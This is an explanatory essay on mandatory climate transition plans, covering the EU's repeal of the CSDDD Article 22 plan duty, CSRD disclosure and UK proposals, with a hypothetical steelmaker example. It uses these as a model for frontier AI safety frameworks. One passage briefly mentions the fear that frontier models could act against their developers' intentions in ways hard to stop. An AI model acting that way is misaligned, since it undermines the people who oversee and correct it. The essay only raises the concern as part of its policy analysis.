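# Mandatory climate transition plans as a model for corporate AI risk plans

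## What a transition plan is and what the law can demand of one

A climate transition plan sets out how a company will change its business to fit a climate goal, and by when. It includes targets, the actions intended to meet them, the funding and the people responsible. Most companies with such a plan wrote it voluntarily. In 2024 the European Union passed a law that would have required large companies to adopt a plan and carry it out, but it repealed that requirement in 2026. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish similar documents about the dangers of their products, and the law now requires some of them to do so.

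Definitions of a transition plan vary in strictness. IFRS S2, the climate standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board, describes it as a part of company strategy that "lays out the entity's targets, actions or resources" for the move to a lower-carbon economy. Read literally, the "or" might allow a plan that contains only a target. The *Disclosure Framework* (2023) of the Transition Plan Taskforce, which the British Treasury launched in 2022, starts from the same definition but recommends that companies also disclose the plan's assumptions, changes to operations and products, dealings with suppliers and government, metrics and targets, and governance. Managers can use such a plan to direct spending, investors to price risk, and regulators or campaigners to hold the company to its public promises.

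The climate goal usually comes from the Paris Agreement, a treaty that states concluded in December 2015. Article 2 sets the aim of holding global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Paris Agreement*, 2016). The treaty places duties on states and none on companies. Each state must prepare and publish a national contribution, pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and submit a new one every five years.

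Scientists have to translate a temperature limit into emissions before anyone can act on it. In a commentary for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, Jackson, Rose and van Asselt cite figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. To limit warming to 1.5°C, the world's net emissions would have to fall 45% between 2019 and the end of 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. Net zero means that removals from the atmosphere balance whatever people still emit.

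Companies count their own emissions in three "scopes", which the GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard* defines:

- **Scope 1** covers direct emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and vehicles.
- **Scope 2** covers emissions from generating the energy that the company buys, chiefly electricity.
- **Scope 3** covers all other indirect emissions in the value chain, in fifteen categories that run from purchased goods and business travel to the use of the products sold.

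Scope 3 can be the largest of the three. For example, an oil company's Scope 3 includes the emissions from drivers burning its petrol. The GHG Protocol's main corporate standard requires companies to account for Scopes 1 and 2 but makes Scope 3 optional, so two companies that claim to have cut "their emissions" may be counting different emissions.

### A steelmaker's plan

A hypothetical steelmaker produces 4 million tonnes of steel a year, all of it using blast furnaces. A blast furnace uses coke, which is made from coal, to remove the oxygen from iron ore. Because the carbon in the coke takes part in this reaction as well as serving as fuel, switching to a cleaner source of heat would not eliminate the emissions. About 72% of the world's steel is made this way, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel*.

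The company takes 2024 as its base year, the year against which it will measure progress. Its target is to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions 35% below that level by 2030, without buying carbon credits. It plans two investments:

- In 2028 it will open an electric arc furnace that melts scrap, at a cost of €500 million, with a capacity of 1 million tonnes a year.
- In 2029 it will open a direct reduction plant, which removes the oxygen from ore with gas and without melting it, together with a second arc furnace. This costs €2.5 billion and can produce 2 million tonnes a year.

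Each new plant replaces the same amount of blast furnace capacity. The table uses the 2024 world averages from *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025), an annual report by the steel industry association worldsteel. For simplicity, it treats them as the company's combined Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

| Route | Tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel | Steel in 2024 (million tonnes) | CO2 in 2024 (million tonnes) | Steel in 2030 (million tonnes) | CO2 in 2030 (million tonnes) |
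|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 2.34 | 4.0 | 9.36 | 1.0 | 2.34 |
| Scrap in an arc furnace | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Direct reduction and arc furnace | 1.47 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.94 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 9.36 | 4.0 | 5.97 |

The target allows 6.08 million tonnes in 2030, which the company will narrowly meet if everything works. The board's Transition Committee oversees the plan. Its chair receives a progress report twice a year, and the committee must approve any delay to either plant. Part of the chief executive's bonus depends on the plants' opening dates.

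The plan also assumes a supply of scrap, an affordable gas price and a grid connection large enough for two arc furnaces, none of which the company controls. It moves some emissions from Scope 1 to Scope 2, because electricity replaces some of the coal, and the resulting savings depend on how the electricity is generated. The Transition Plan Taskforce asks companies to state such assumptions openly, partly to guard against "greenwishing", by which it means relying too heavily on optimistic expectations about, for example, new technology. A critic would also object that the plan has no target for Scope 3, which here includes mining the ore and coal and customers' processing of the steel.

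### The four demands

A law can require this company to disclose whatever plan it has, to adopt a plan, to implement the plan, or to achieve the plan's targets. Each of these four demands is stronger than the one before it.

Under a duty to disclose, the steelmaker must tell the public what its plan is. It would breach the duty if it left the plan out of its annual report, or if it published the 35% target without disclosing that the board had found no money for the second plant. A rival with no plan would comply as long as it said that it had none.

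The EU's law of this type is the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which governs what large companies must publish about sustainability. As a directive, it tells member states what rules to enact in national law. Since the amending directive Omnibus I came into force on 18 March 2026, the CSRD has covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). These companies must disclose a transition plan if they have one. A company without a plan must say whether it will adopt one and, if so, when, as the law firm Linklaters' *ESG Quick Guide* explains.

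Under a duty to adopt a plan, a company that has no plan is in breach, and one with an incomplete plan can be too. If the law requires targets for every fifth year up to 2050, the steelmaker is in breach because its plan stops at 2030. But the duty doesn't require the company to carry out its plan, so a board that approves a complete plan and never orders a furnace has still complied.

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) goes beyond reporting and regulates conduct. It requires very large companies to address actual and potential harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and the business partners in their chains of activities, and it sets rules on liability for violations. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the threshold for EU companies at more than 5,000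 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and for non-EU companies at more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026). Article 22 of the original version also required companies to adopt a climate transition plan and put it into effect, but Omnibus I deleted this duty before it had applied to any company.

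A duty to implement a plan, rather than only adopt one, is the first that affects how the company makes steel. Suppose that in 2027 the steelmaker's board shelves the direct reduction plant because steel prices have dipped, and spends the money on relining its old blast furnaces. In 2030 it makes 3 million tonnes of steel in blast furnaces and 1 million from scrap, and emits 7.71 million tonnes of CO2, a cut of about 18%. The company has breached a duty to implement because it chose not to carry out its plan.

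Now suppose that the board builds both plants on schedule, but the grid operator connects the second one two years late. The old blast furnaces have to keep running, and emissions in 2030 are again 7.71 million tonnes. This time the company has carried out everything in its plan that it controlled, so it has a good answer to a claim that it failed to implement the plan. Under a duty to achieve, it has no such answer, because it promised a 35% cut and delivered 18%, and the reason for the shortfall does not matter unless the law makes an exception for it.

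A duty to achieve would miss some failures that a duty to implement would catch. If a recession cut the company's output to 2.6 million tonnes, its emissions would fall to 6.08 million tonnes and it would meet the target without building anything. It could reach the same figure by selling 1.4 million tonnes of blast furnace capacity to a competitor that kept running it. The Transition Plan Taskforce warns against this sort of "paper decarbonisation", in which a company reduces its own reported emissions but the economy as a whole emits as much as before.

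Jackson and colleagues argue that a planning duty without implementation could become a box-ticking exercise, but they accept that both of the stronger demands raise difficulties. A duty to implement raises fair concerns about cost and feasibility, since companies depend on infrastructure and public policy, and auditors have little experience in checking forward-looking assumptions. They prefer to require companies to take credible steps towards delivering the plan, without requiring them to guarantee the outcome. The Paris Agreement treats states similarly. A state must have a national contribution, publish it and pursue measures aimed at achieving it, but the treaty does not explicitly require the state to meet its target.

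All four demands leave open whether a 35% cut is enough. In 2025 the British government consulted on whether to make transition plans mandatory. According to Linklaters, the consultation covered designing, disclosing and implementing a plan, and separately whether the plan should align with climate goals. The steelmaker's 35% cut is smaller than the global 45% and starts from a later base year. The company could reply that steel is harder to decarbonise than electricity and should be allowed more time. Others might say that a rich company in a rich country ought to move faster than the average. Science does not settle how to divide a global reduction among companies. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court, in a case against Shell, accepted the global figure but declined to convert it directly into an obligation for one company. Everyone in this dispute still uses the same unit, the tonne of CO2, and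 the same limit on warming.

### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas other systems are built for a single job, such as reading X-rays. Because the frontier moves, any fixed list of models soon goes out of date. Several laws therefore define the category by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, with thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. Few companies work at this scale, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People fear that such models could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or that they could act against their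 developers' intentions in ways that are hard to stop.

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a typical framework, the developer might commit to testing, before it releases a model, whether the model substantially helps someone without training in biology produce a dangerous pathogen. If so, the developer will not release the model until the specified safeguards against misuse and theft are in place. The framework may also name the executive who makes the decision. Developers first wrote these documents voluntarily, and some laws now require them.

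The steelmaker's plan and the invented AI framework both set out in advance how a company will handle a harm that falls largely on other people, and in both cases outsiders want some assurance that the company will keep its word. But the steelmaker's plan has a base year, a quantity and a deadline, while the framework's biology test has a trigger that the developer's next model might set off, or that none of its models might ever set off. There is also no equivalent of the tonne of CO2 or the 1.5°C goal to show how much AI risk is too much. Which of the four demands could a law place on AI developers, and what would it measure compliance against?

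## The EU duty to adopt a climate plan and its repeal

Article 22 of the CSDDD required companies to adopt a climate plan and implement it. Article 15 of the original proposal, which the European Commission published on 23 February 2022 as the drafter of EU legislation, required them only to adopt a plan, as Rocha explains in *The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. The duty to implement the plan was added during negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states.

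### What Article 22 required

The last version of the duty before its repeal, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2025), covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in worldwide turnover. It also covered non-EU companies with more than €450 million in turnover inside the EU, the parent companies of groups that reached these thresholds, and some franchise businesses with a lower turnover. The duty applied only if a company met the thresholds two years running. It covered banks and insurers but not investment funds. A parent company could adopt one plan on behalf of its subsidiaries, though the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The CS3D's obligation on climate change* notes that the subsidiaries still had to follow it.

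The plan had to aim, "through best efforts", to make the company's business model and strategy compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and with the EU's target of climate neutrality by 2050. Where relevant, it also had to deal with the company's exposure to coal, oil and gas. The directive's preamble called this an obligation of means, so a company that made the required effort and still missed a target would not have been in breach.

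Article 22 then listed what the plan had to contain, beginning with targets for 2030 and every fifth year up to 2050. Where appropriate, these had to include absolute targets for Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions in each significant category. An absolute target limits total emissions, whereas an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, so a growing company can meet an intensity target while its total emissions rise. The hypothetical steelmaker, whose plan stops at 2030, would have had to add targets for 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, and either set a Scope 3 target or explain why one was not appropriate.

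All the targets had to rest on "conclusive scientific evidence". The preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, explained this as evidence that has independent scientific validation and is consistent with the 1.5°C limit as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it. Companies also had to take into account the recommendations of the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change. This definition of evidence would have excluded a target that a company had made up. It would have been less helpful in a dispute over the steelmaker's 35% target, because the steelmaker could cite a validated pathway that gives heavy industry more time, and a campaigner could cite one that gives it less. Both pathways might meet the definition, so the word "conclusive" overstates how certain the evidence could have been.

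The plan also had to describe the company's "decarbonisation levers", meaning its main ways of cutting emissions, and the key actions it planned, including, where appropriate, new technologies and changes to what it sells. It had to explain and quantify the investments and funding behind the plan. The steelmaker's plan puts the cost of its new plants at €3 billion. Because the text refers to funding as well as investment, the board would probably also have had to say where the money was coming from.

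Finally, the plan had to describe the role of the company's administrative, management and supervisory bodies, but Article 22 did not prescribe what that role should be. The steelmaker, whose Transition Committee must approve any delay, could have met this requirement with an honest description, and so could a rival whose board spent only twenty minutes a year on the plan.

The company had to update the plan every 12 months and describe its progress towards the targets. Article 22 contained no explicit rule against a company weakening its own plan (a non-regression rule), so a company could have used an annual update to lower a target, as long as the new target still fitted the 1.5°C aim.

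Many companies could have met the duty to adopt a plan without writing a second document. Article 22 treated a company that reported a transition plan under the CSRD as having adopted one, and it treated a subsidiary included in its parent's reported plan the same way. According to the preamble, these companies still had to carry out the plan and update it each year. Article 22 left open whether reporting a poorly designed plan was enough. If the steelmaker's CSRD plan had no target after 2030, the company could argue that it had still met the duty to adopt by reporting the plan. A regulator could reply that the directive mentions design separately from adoption, and that the plan's design was defective.

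### Supervision, fines and liability

Each member state had to appoint at least one independent authority to supervise companies. The scope of its review matters because a duty to carry out a plan is worth little if nobody is allowed to check whether the company is doing so.

Article 25 required the authorities to supervise the "adoption and design" of the plan in accordance with Article 22(1). At a minimum, they had to check that the plan contained every element the law required (a completeness review). They could probably also judge whether the measures were good enough (an adequacy review), because Article 22(1) included the 1.5°C aim as well as the list of contents. The directive did not say how an authority should decide whether a steelmaker's furnaces were compatible with 1.5°C.

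The text is ambiguous about execution. Article 25 mentioned only the plan's adoption and design. It also let authorities demand information and investigate compliance with Articles 7 to 16, which contain the human rights and environmental duties, but not with Article 22, which contained the climate plan duty. A company whose board had shelved its direct reduction plant could therefore have argued that the regulator had no power to ask about it.

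But Article 24 required the authorities to supervise compliance with all of Article 22, including the plan's implementation. Another part of Article 25 allowed them to investigate a possible breach of any national provision adopted under the directive and order the company to end an infringement. The preamble said that authorities should "at least" supervise the plan's adoption and design. The better reading is that a member state could have let its regulator examine implementation but did not clearly have to. In a country that did only the minimum, the regulator would have read plans and their annual updates, but it would have been unclear who, if anyone, supervised the duty to implement them.

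Any person or organisation with objective grounds to believe that a company was breaking the rules could have submitted a "substantiated concern", which the authority would have had to assess. If the authority refused to act, those with a legitimate interest in the matter could have asked a court or another independent body to review its decision.

The directive's fines applied to breaches of Article 22 as well as its other provisions. Member states had to set the maximum fine at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. If the steelmaker had a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum would have been at least €150 million. A regulator could impose a much smaller fine after weighing the gravity of the breach, the company's efforts to put it right and what it had gained. If the company didn't pay, the regulator had to name it publicly.

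The directive's rules on compensation, by contrast, did not cover Article 22. Under Article 29, a company was liable for damage if it intentionally or negligently failed to comply with Articles 10 and 11, the duties to prevent and end harm to human rights and the environment. A farmer whose land had flooded could not have sued the steelmaker under Article 29 for failing to carry out its climate plan, but could still have tried a claim under national liability law, which the article did not change.

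### How the duty disappeared

On 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to simplify the EU's sustainability laws. It proposed removing the words "put into effect" from Article 22 but keeping the duty to adopt a plan. Companies would still have had to set out implementing actions in the plan, but the directive would no longer have required them to take those actions. This would have returned the duty to roughly what the Commission had proposed in 2022. The Commission's stated reason was to align the CSDDD with the wording of the CSRD. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency fourth compromise text, additional changes* (2025), which governments discussed that June, repeats this reason.

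In April 2025, Parliament and the Council adopted a separate "stop-the-clock" directive, which moved the first companies' compliance date from July 2027 to July 2028. This gave them more time to continue the harder negotiations about content.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft negotiating mandate dated 21 June, records that several governments' delegations wanted to keep the obligations in Article 22 and several others wanted to delete the article. The presidency, the government chairing the talks, offered a compromise. Companies would only have had to adopt a plan, and supervisory authorities would have had the power to advise them on its design and implementation rather than enforce the duty.

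Pressure also came from outside the EU. In a joint statement on trade with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU committed to try to keep the CSDDD and CSRD from unduly restricting transatlantic trade (quoted in JPX, 2025).

The European Parliament went further than the Commission or the Council, adopting a negotiating position in November 2025 that would delete the plan duty entirely. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on that basis in December, and Parliament approved the text on 16 December. The Council approved it on 24 February 2026, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). It was published on 26 February, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* (2026), exactly a year after the Commission's proposal.

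The final law removed the whole climate plan duty, not only the duty to carry out the plan. The relevant provision in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) reads in full, "Article 22 is deleted". Omnibus I also removed the climate plan from the directive's statement of its subject matter and deleted the sentence on supervising the plan's adoption and design. It cancelled the guidance on transition plans that the Commission was supposed to publish by July 2027, and removed the clause under which the Commission would have reviewed how the climate rules were working. A company that has no climate plan when the remaining duties begin to apply in July 2029 will not be in breach of any plan duty in the CSDDD. The CSRD still requires a company to disclose a plan if it has one.

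Omnibus I also weakened enforcement of the remaining rules. It deleted the EU-wide ground for compensation and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €90 million for the steelmaker if it is large enough to remain in scope.

### The case for repeal

The preamble to Omnibus I justifies the repeal in one short paragraph. It describes the transition plan provisions as disproportionate, particularly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisory authorities, and adds that they could lead to legal uncertainty. It presents repeal as necessary to streamline companies' obligations and make the directive more targeted. The paragraph gives no estimate of the burden. Elsewhere the preamble relies on the report *The future of European competitiveness*, which called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden", but that criticism concerned the framework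 as a whole.

The cost argument has some force. Companies need staff and consultants to set five targets, gather Scope 3 data from hundreds of suppliers and revise the plan every year. National authorities would have had to hire people who understood steel, aviation, banking and supermarkets well enough to judge a plan in each industry.

How much of this cost the repeal saved depends on the company. A company already planning to report a transition plan under the CSRD would have satisfied the duty to adopt one at little extra expense. For such a company, the costly part of Article 22 was the duty to carry out the plan, and the Commission had already proposed to drop that duty. Deleting the whole article mainly helped companies that had no plan and did not want one, and their saving is hard to describe as the removal of duplicate paperwork.

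The complaint about legal uncertainty is easier to support from the text. Article 22 relied on the phrases "best efforts", "where appropriate" and "compatible", and companies faced a possible fine of 5% of turnover. A director could not have learned from the directive whether a 35% cut was enough. The Commission's guidance, due a year before the first companies had to comply, might have helped. But it could not have settled each company's fair share, so much of the uncertainty would have remained until regulators and courts dealt with actual cases.

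### The case against repeal

Some of the strongest objections date from when the Commission wanted only to drop the words "put into effect". *EU legal academics express concern about the weakening of Article 22 CSDDD*, a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argued that states would fail to meet their legal obligation to regulate corporate emissions. The academics expected the internal market to fragment and the risk of litigation to rise as companies faced differing national rules instead of a common one. They also thought that companies that disclosed a plan but did not follow it would be more exposed to liability, and that the transition would be more disorderly and costly for companies without rules to guide them.

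Deleting the whole article strengthens the objection about fragmentation, because there is no longer even a common duty to adopt a plan. It weakens the objection about disclosure without follow-through for some companies, since claimants have no published promise to cite against a company without a public plan. This gives companies a reason not to publish detailed plans, because doing so carries a legal risk that competitors avoid by publishing nothing.

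On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, used it to make the strongest version of the argument about those obligations. Its *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025) claimed that removing or diluting Article 22 would put the EU and its member states in breach of their legal obligations. After the deal, its *Europe is rolling back key corporate responsibility laws* called the deletion "arguably the most damaging change" in the package.

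The opinion does not easily support the claim of a breach. Advisory opinions are not binding, although they carry great weight as statements of the law. A duty to regulate private emitters also does not obviously require this particular instrument. The EU has other ways of regulating emissions, including making power stations and steelworks pay for the carbon they emit. ClientEarth would need to show that these other measures are insufficient without Article 22. The opinion does, however, make it harder for a government to argue that corporate emissions fall outside international law.

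Other critics attacked the way the EU made the decision. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration. According to Çalık's *From Statute to Courtroom*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had prepared its proposal without an adequate impact assessment or meaningful consultation. Çalık also reports a warning from the European Central Bank (ECB) that narrowing the scope of the CSRD and CSDDD could deprive supervisors and markets of information they need to oversee financial stability.

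The Ombudsman's finding weakens the official case for repeal, which rests on a judgement of proportionality. Making that judgement properly requires comparing costs with benefits, which is the purpose of an impact assessment. The deletion also went further than the Commission had proposed, so even a thorough assessment of the original proposal would have examined a milder change. Neither the finding nor the ECB's warning settles whether Article 22 was a good law. The finding concerns procedure, and a badly prepared proposal may still be right. The ECB's warning, as Çalık describes it, was about how many companies would be covered, so it concerned missing data more than missing plans.

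*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 report from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, focuses on a closed meeting that the Commission held on 6 February 2025 in place of a public consultation. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the Commission's list represented business interests, and 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. Leaving aside EU-level associations, the participants came from only 12 of the 27 member states. Twelve organisations were not in the EU's register of lobbyists. The Commission did not publish the list, and Transparency International EU obtained it 17 months after the meeting through a formal request for documents.

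The report also found that small businesses and their representatives accounted for less than 4% of the lobby meetings held by Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on Omnibus I, and by Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, and his staff. Relief for small businesses had been one of the main justifications for the reform. In 2025, Warborn met organisations linked to American interests more often than those from any other country, including his native Sweden. ExxonMobil, the American oil company, met Dombrovskis the day before the closed meeting and later claimed that the CSDDD had been "modified because of our advocacy".

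These figures show that large companies had much better access than anyone else, but they are weaker evidence of what that access achieved. A company has its own reasons to say that its lobbying works, and ExxonMobil's claim was about the directive in general. The proposal that followed the February meeting kept the duty to adopt a plan, so who attended that meeting cannot alone explain the deletion. Warborn's meetings are more relevant because Parliament pressed for deletion. But a majority of its members had to vote for it, and many of them may have wanted fewer rules for business regardless of the lobbying.

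### Whether a climate duty survives

Some lawyers argue that the CSDDD still requires companies to deal with their emissions through the general due diligence duties that Omnibus I left in place. Companies must identify actual and potential "adverse environmental impacts" and take appropriate measures to prevent, reduce or end them. If greenhouse gas emissions cause such impacts, a company has to act on them even without Article 22.

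The argument depends on Article 3, which defines an adverse environmental impact as one that results from breaching certain prohibitions and obligations listed in the directive's annex. One of these, point 15, prohibits measurable environmental degradation that harms people in specified ways, for example by damaging their health or substantially impairing food production. Its examples of degradation include "harmful emissions" as well as water and air pollution. Çalık, citing work by Riccardi and others, argues that because "harmful emissions" are listed separately, the term can plausibly be read to include greenhouse gases. Climate change damages health and harvests. Omnibus I amended other definitions in Article 3 but left this one and the annex unchanged.

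In September 2026, ClientEarth and Frank Bold, a public interest law organisation, published *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, a guide for the governments that have to write the directive into national law. In it, Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments clarify that environmental degradation includes climate-related impacts, and that they remove or clarify the words "measurable" and "substantially" in point 15. They accept that the definition is complex enough for companies to interpret it in different ways, which would create legal uncertainty. These requests are sensible, but they also indicate that the present text is far from settling whether the definition covers climate change, since governments would not need to add this clarification if it clearly did.

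The structure of the original directive is a serious difficulty for this reading. Article 1 listed the duties on human rights and environmental impacts in one point and the climate plan in another. Verfassungsblog (2024), a commentary published before the directive took effect, likewise described two ways of addressing environmental impacts: due diligence for breaches of environmental prohibitions, and transition plans for climate change. On this view, lawmakers created a separate climate duty and then repealed it. It would be odd if the due diligence duties had included the same duty all along, in vaguer words and with a right to compensation.

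Supporters can reply that the two duties served different purposes. Article 22 concerned whether a company's strategy was compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, whereas due diligence concerns particular harms and what the company does to prevent them. Laws often overlap, and repealing one provision does not narrow another that lawmakers chose to leave alone. The question also predates the repeal under Omnibus I. In *EU Climate Change Due Diligence* (2022), a paper on the Commission's first proposal, the Institute for European Environmental Policy asked whether the general duties covered climate change and whether the separate climate article was a "red herring".

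The reasons given for the repeal count against the surviving duty, though not decisively. Lawmakers objected to the burden and legal uncertainty of Article 22, but a climate duty inferred from two words in an annex would be more uncertain, since Article 22 at least specified dates and contents. A court would hesitate to replace Article 22 with such a duty if it gave weight to the purpose of Omnibus I. Omnibus I also added a paragraph to Article 1, under which the directive's rules do not affect EU or national law on climate change "other than general due diligence obligations". Companies can cite this paragraph as a sign that climate belongs to other laws, while campaigners can cite the exception, which seems to assume that general due diligence may relate to climate.

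Causation would also be hard to prove. Neighbours of a factory that poisons a river can measure the damage and trace it to a pipe, but the steelmaker's 9.36 million tonnes of CO2 mix with everyone else's, and no particular failed harvest follows from them. A court could decide that contributing to a measurable harm is enough. But point 15 prohibits causing measurable degradation, and the steelmaker would argue that its share cannot be measured in any drought or flood. This is presumably why the guide wants the word changed.

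Even if the argument succeeded, the resulting duty would differ from the old one. Due diligence might require a company to write and carry out an action plan for preventing a particular harm, but it would not require targets for 2030 and every fifth year to 2050, or compatibility with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Omnibus I requires companies to reassess their measures at least every five years, whereas Article 22 required them to update their plans every year. Companies may also deal with their most severe and likely impacts first, and they face no penalty merely for leaving a less significant one until later.

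The duty would also miss the largest source of some companies' emissions. Once a product leaves the company, due diligence covers only partners who distribute, transport or store it on the company's behalf. An oil company would have to consider emissions from its refineries and perhaps its tankers, but not from drivers burning its petrol. Van den Berghe and colleagues themselves criticise the omission of product use, sale and disposal. Article 22 would have required the same company to set Scope 3 targets where appropriate.

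A surviving duty could be stronger than Article 22 in one respect. Supervisory authorities have express powers to investigate compliance with the due diligence duties, which concern what companies do. Under Article 22, it was doubtful whether an authority could look beyond the adoption and design of a plan. An authority that accepted the climate reading could therefore examine the steelmaker's conduct as well as its documents. It would have far fewer companies to examine, since the guide puts the number still covered at 2,907. Environmental groups could still submit concerns to it, but ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* notes that Omnibus I removed civil society organisations from the definition of stakeholders, whom companies must consult.

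The surviving-duty argument is therefore a possible reading of the directive, but probably not the one a court is most likely to adopt. Member states could make it less important by passing their own climate laws. The amended Article 4 prevents them from departing from the core due diligence rules, but it lets them adopt provisions with a more specific objective or field to protect the climate differently. That appears to leave room for a national duty to adopt and carry out a transition plan. A government that wanted one might do better to present it as a climate law than as an extension of due diligence, because companies could more easily argue that the directive forbids a duty resembling general due diligence. Governments have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply a year later, so a court ruling on the climate reading of point 15 is unlikely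 before the 2030s.

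## Duties to disclose a plan in the EU and the UK

With Article 22 gone, the CSRD is the EU's main general law on corporate climate plans. A law that only requires disclosure can still influence plans, because it can prescribe what a published plan must cover and require a company without one to say so publicly. If a company lies, investors or regulators may be able to take it to court. The law leaves investors, lenders and campaigners, rather than officials, to judge whether the plan is good enough.

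### What the CSRD requires after Omnibus I

The CSRD sets out in general terms the duties of the large companies it covers, and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) supply the detail. The Commission adopts these standards under powers the directive gives it, and the European Parliament and the Council can object.

Under the first version of the ESRS, a company with a transition plan has to explain how its emission targets are compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to Linklaters, it must also disclose its main ways of cutting emissions, its key actions, how the plan fits its strategy and financial planning, whether its governing bodies have approved the plan, and what progress it has made. The hypothetical steelmaker could describe its two new plants and its Transition Committee fairly easily, but explaining how a 35% cut by 2030 fits the 1.5°C limit would be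 harder. The company would still have given an explanation even if readers found it unconvincing.

A company without a plan has to disclose much less. If it does not intend to adopt one, it need only say so. If it says it will adopt one by 2029, journalists and shareholders can check whether it did, but the company breaks no duty to adopt a plan if it honestly changes its mind in 2028.

On 3 July 2026 the Commission adopted a simplified version of the standards. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected before the scrutiny period ended on 4 September, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). Companies must use the new version for reporting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2027 (Grant Thornton, 2026). For the 2026 financial year, they can apply the old standards, the new ones, or the old ones with some of the new reliefs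 (EY, 2026).

The revision changes the detailed standards but not the directive, so the duty to disclose a plan remains even if the simplified standards require less detail. Companies have little official help with writing a plan. EFRAG, which advises the Commission on the standards, was drafting guidance on transition plans but stopped in February 2025 because of the Omnibus I proposal.

### The Transition Plan Taskforce and IFRS S2

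More detailed recommendations came from Britain's Transition Plan Taskforce, whose job was to develop a "gold standard" for disclosing plans. It built its 2023 framework on three principles: ambition, action and accountability. Five elements put these principles into practice:

- **Foundations** covers the plan's objectives, its assumptions and what it means for the business model. The steelmaker would state its 35% target here, along with its reliance on scrap, gas and a grid connection.
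- **Implementation strategy** covers changes to operations and products and the money to pay for them, such as the €3 billion for new plants.
- **Engagement strategy** covers dealings with suppliers, customers, the rest of the industry and government. The steelmaker might describe its talks with the grid operator.
- **Metrics and targets** covers the figures by which outsiders can follow progress.
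- **Governance** covers who oversees the plan, and how pay and training support it.

Ambition corresponds to the foundations, action to the two strategies, and accountability to the last two elements. The framework divides the five elements into 19 sub-elements, each with non-binding recommendations that use either "shall" or "may". The taskforce used "shall" for what it considered necessary in any good plan, provided that the information is material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions.

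In 2024 the IFRS Foundation, the parent organisation of the International Sustainability Standards Board, took over the taskforce's disclosure materials, and the taskforce has since disbanded. The board used the materials to write guidance on transition plans, which it published in June 2025. The British recommendations reached a worldwide audience this way, but as an aid to applying IFRS S2, a standard that requires much less than they do.

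IFRS S2 requires a company to disclose information about "any climate-related transition plan the entity has", including the key assumptions behind it and what it depends on. It does not require the company to write a plan or to publish an existing plan in full. A company with climate targets must also say how it plans to meet them, even if it says it has no transition plan. The standard has legal force only where a government or regulator adopts it. The British government published its own version, part of the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards (UK SRS), in February 2026.

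### British policy on mandatory plans

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised a stronger requirement, and the UK government's *Climate-related transition plan requirements* (2025) repeats the commitment. Both regulated financial institutions (including banks, insurers and pension funds) and FTSE 100 companies (the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange) would have to "develop and implement credible transition plans" aligned with the 1.5°C goal.

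The UK government's consultation ran from 25 June to 17 September 2025 and included options short of a full mandate. On disclosure, the government asked whether companies should have to develop and publish a plan or only explain why they had not published one. On implementation, it asked whether pressure from investors was enough or whether companies should have to deliver the parts of a plan under their operational control. Under the second option, a steelmaker would not be held responsible for a late grid connection. The government also asked about aligning plans with net zero by 2050, with interim targets every five to ten years.

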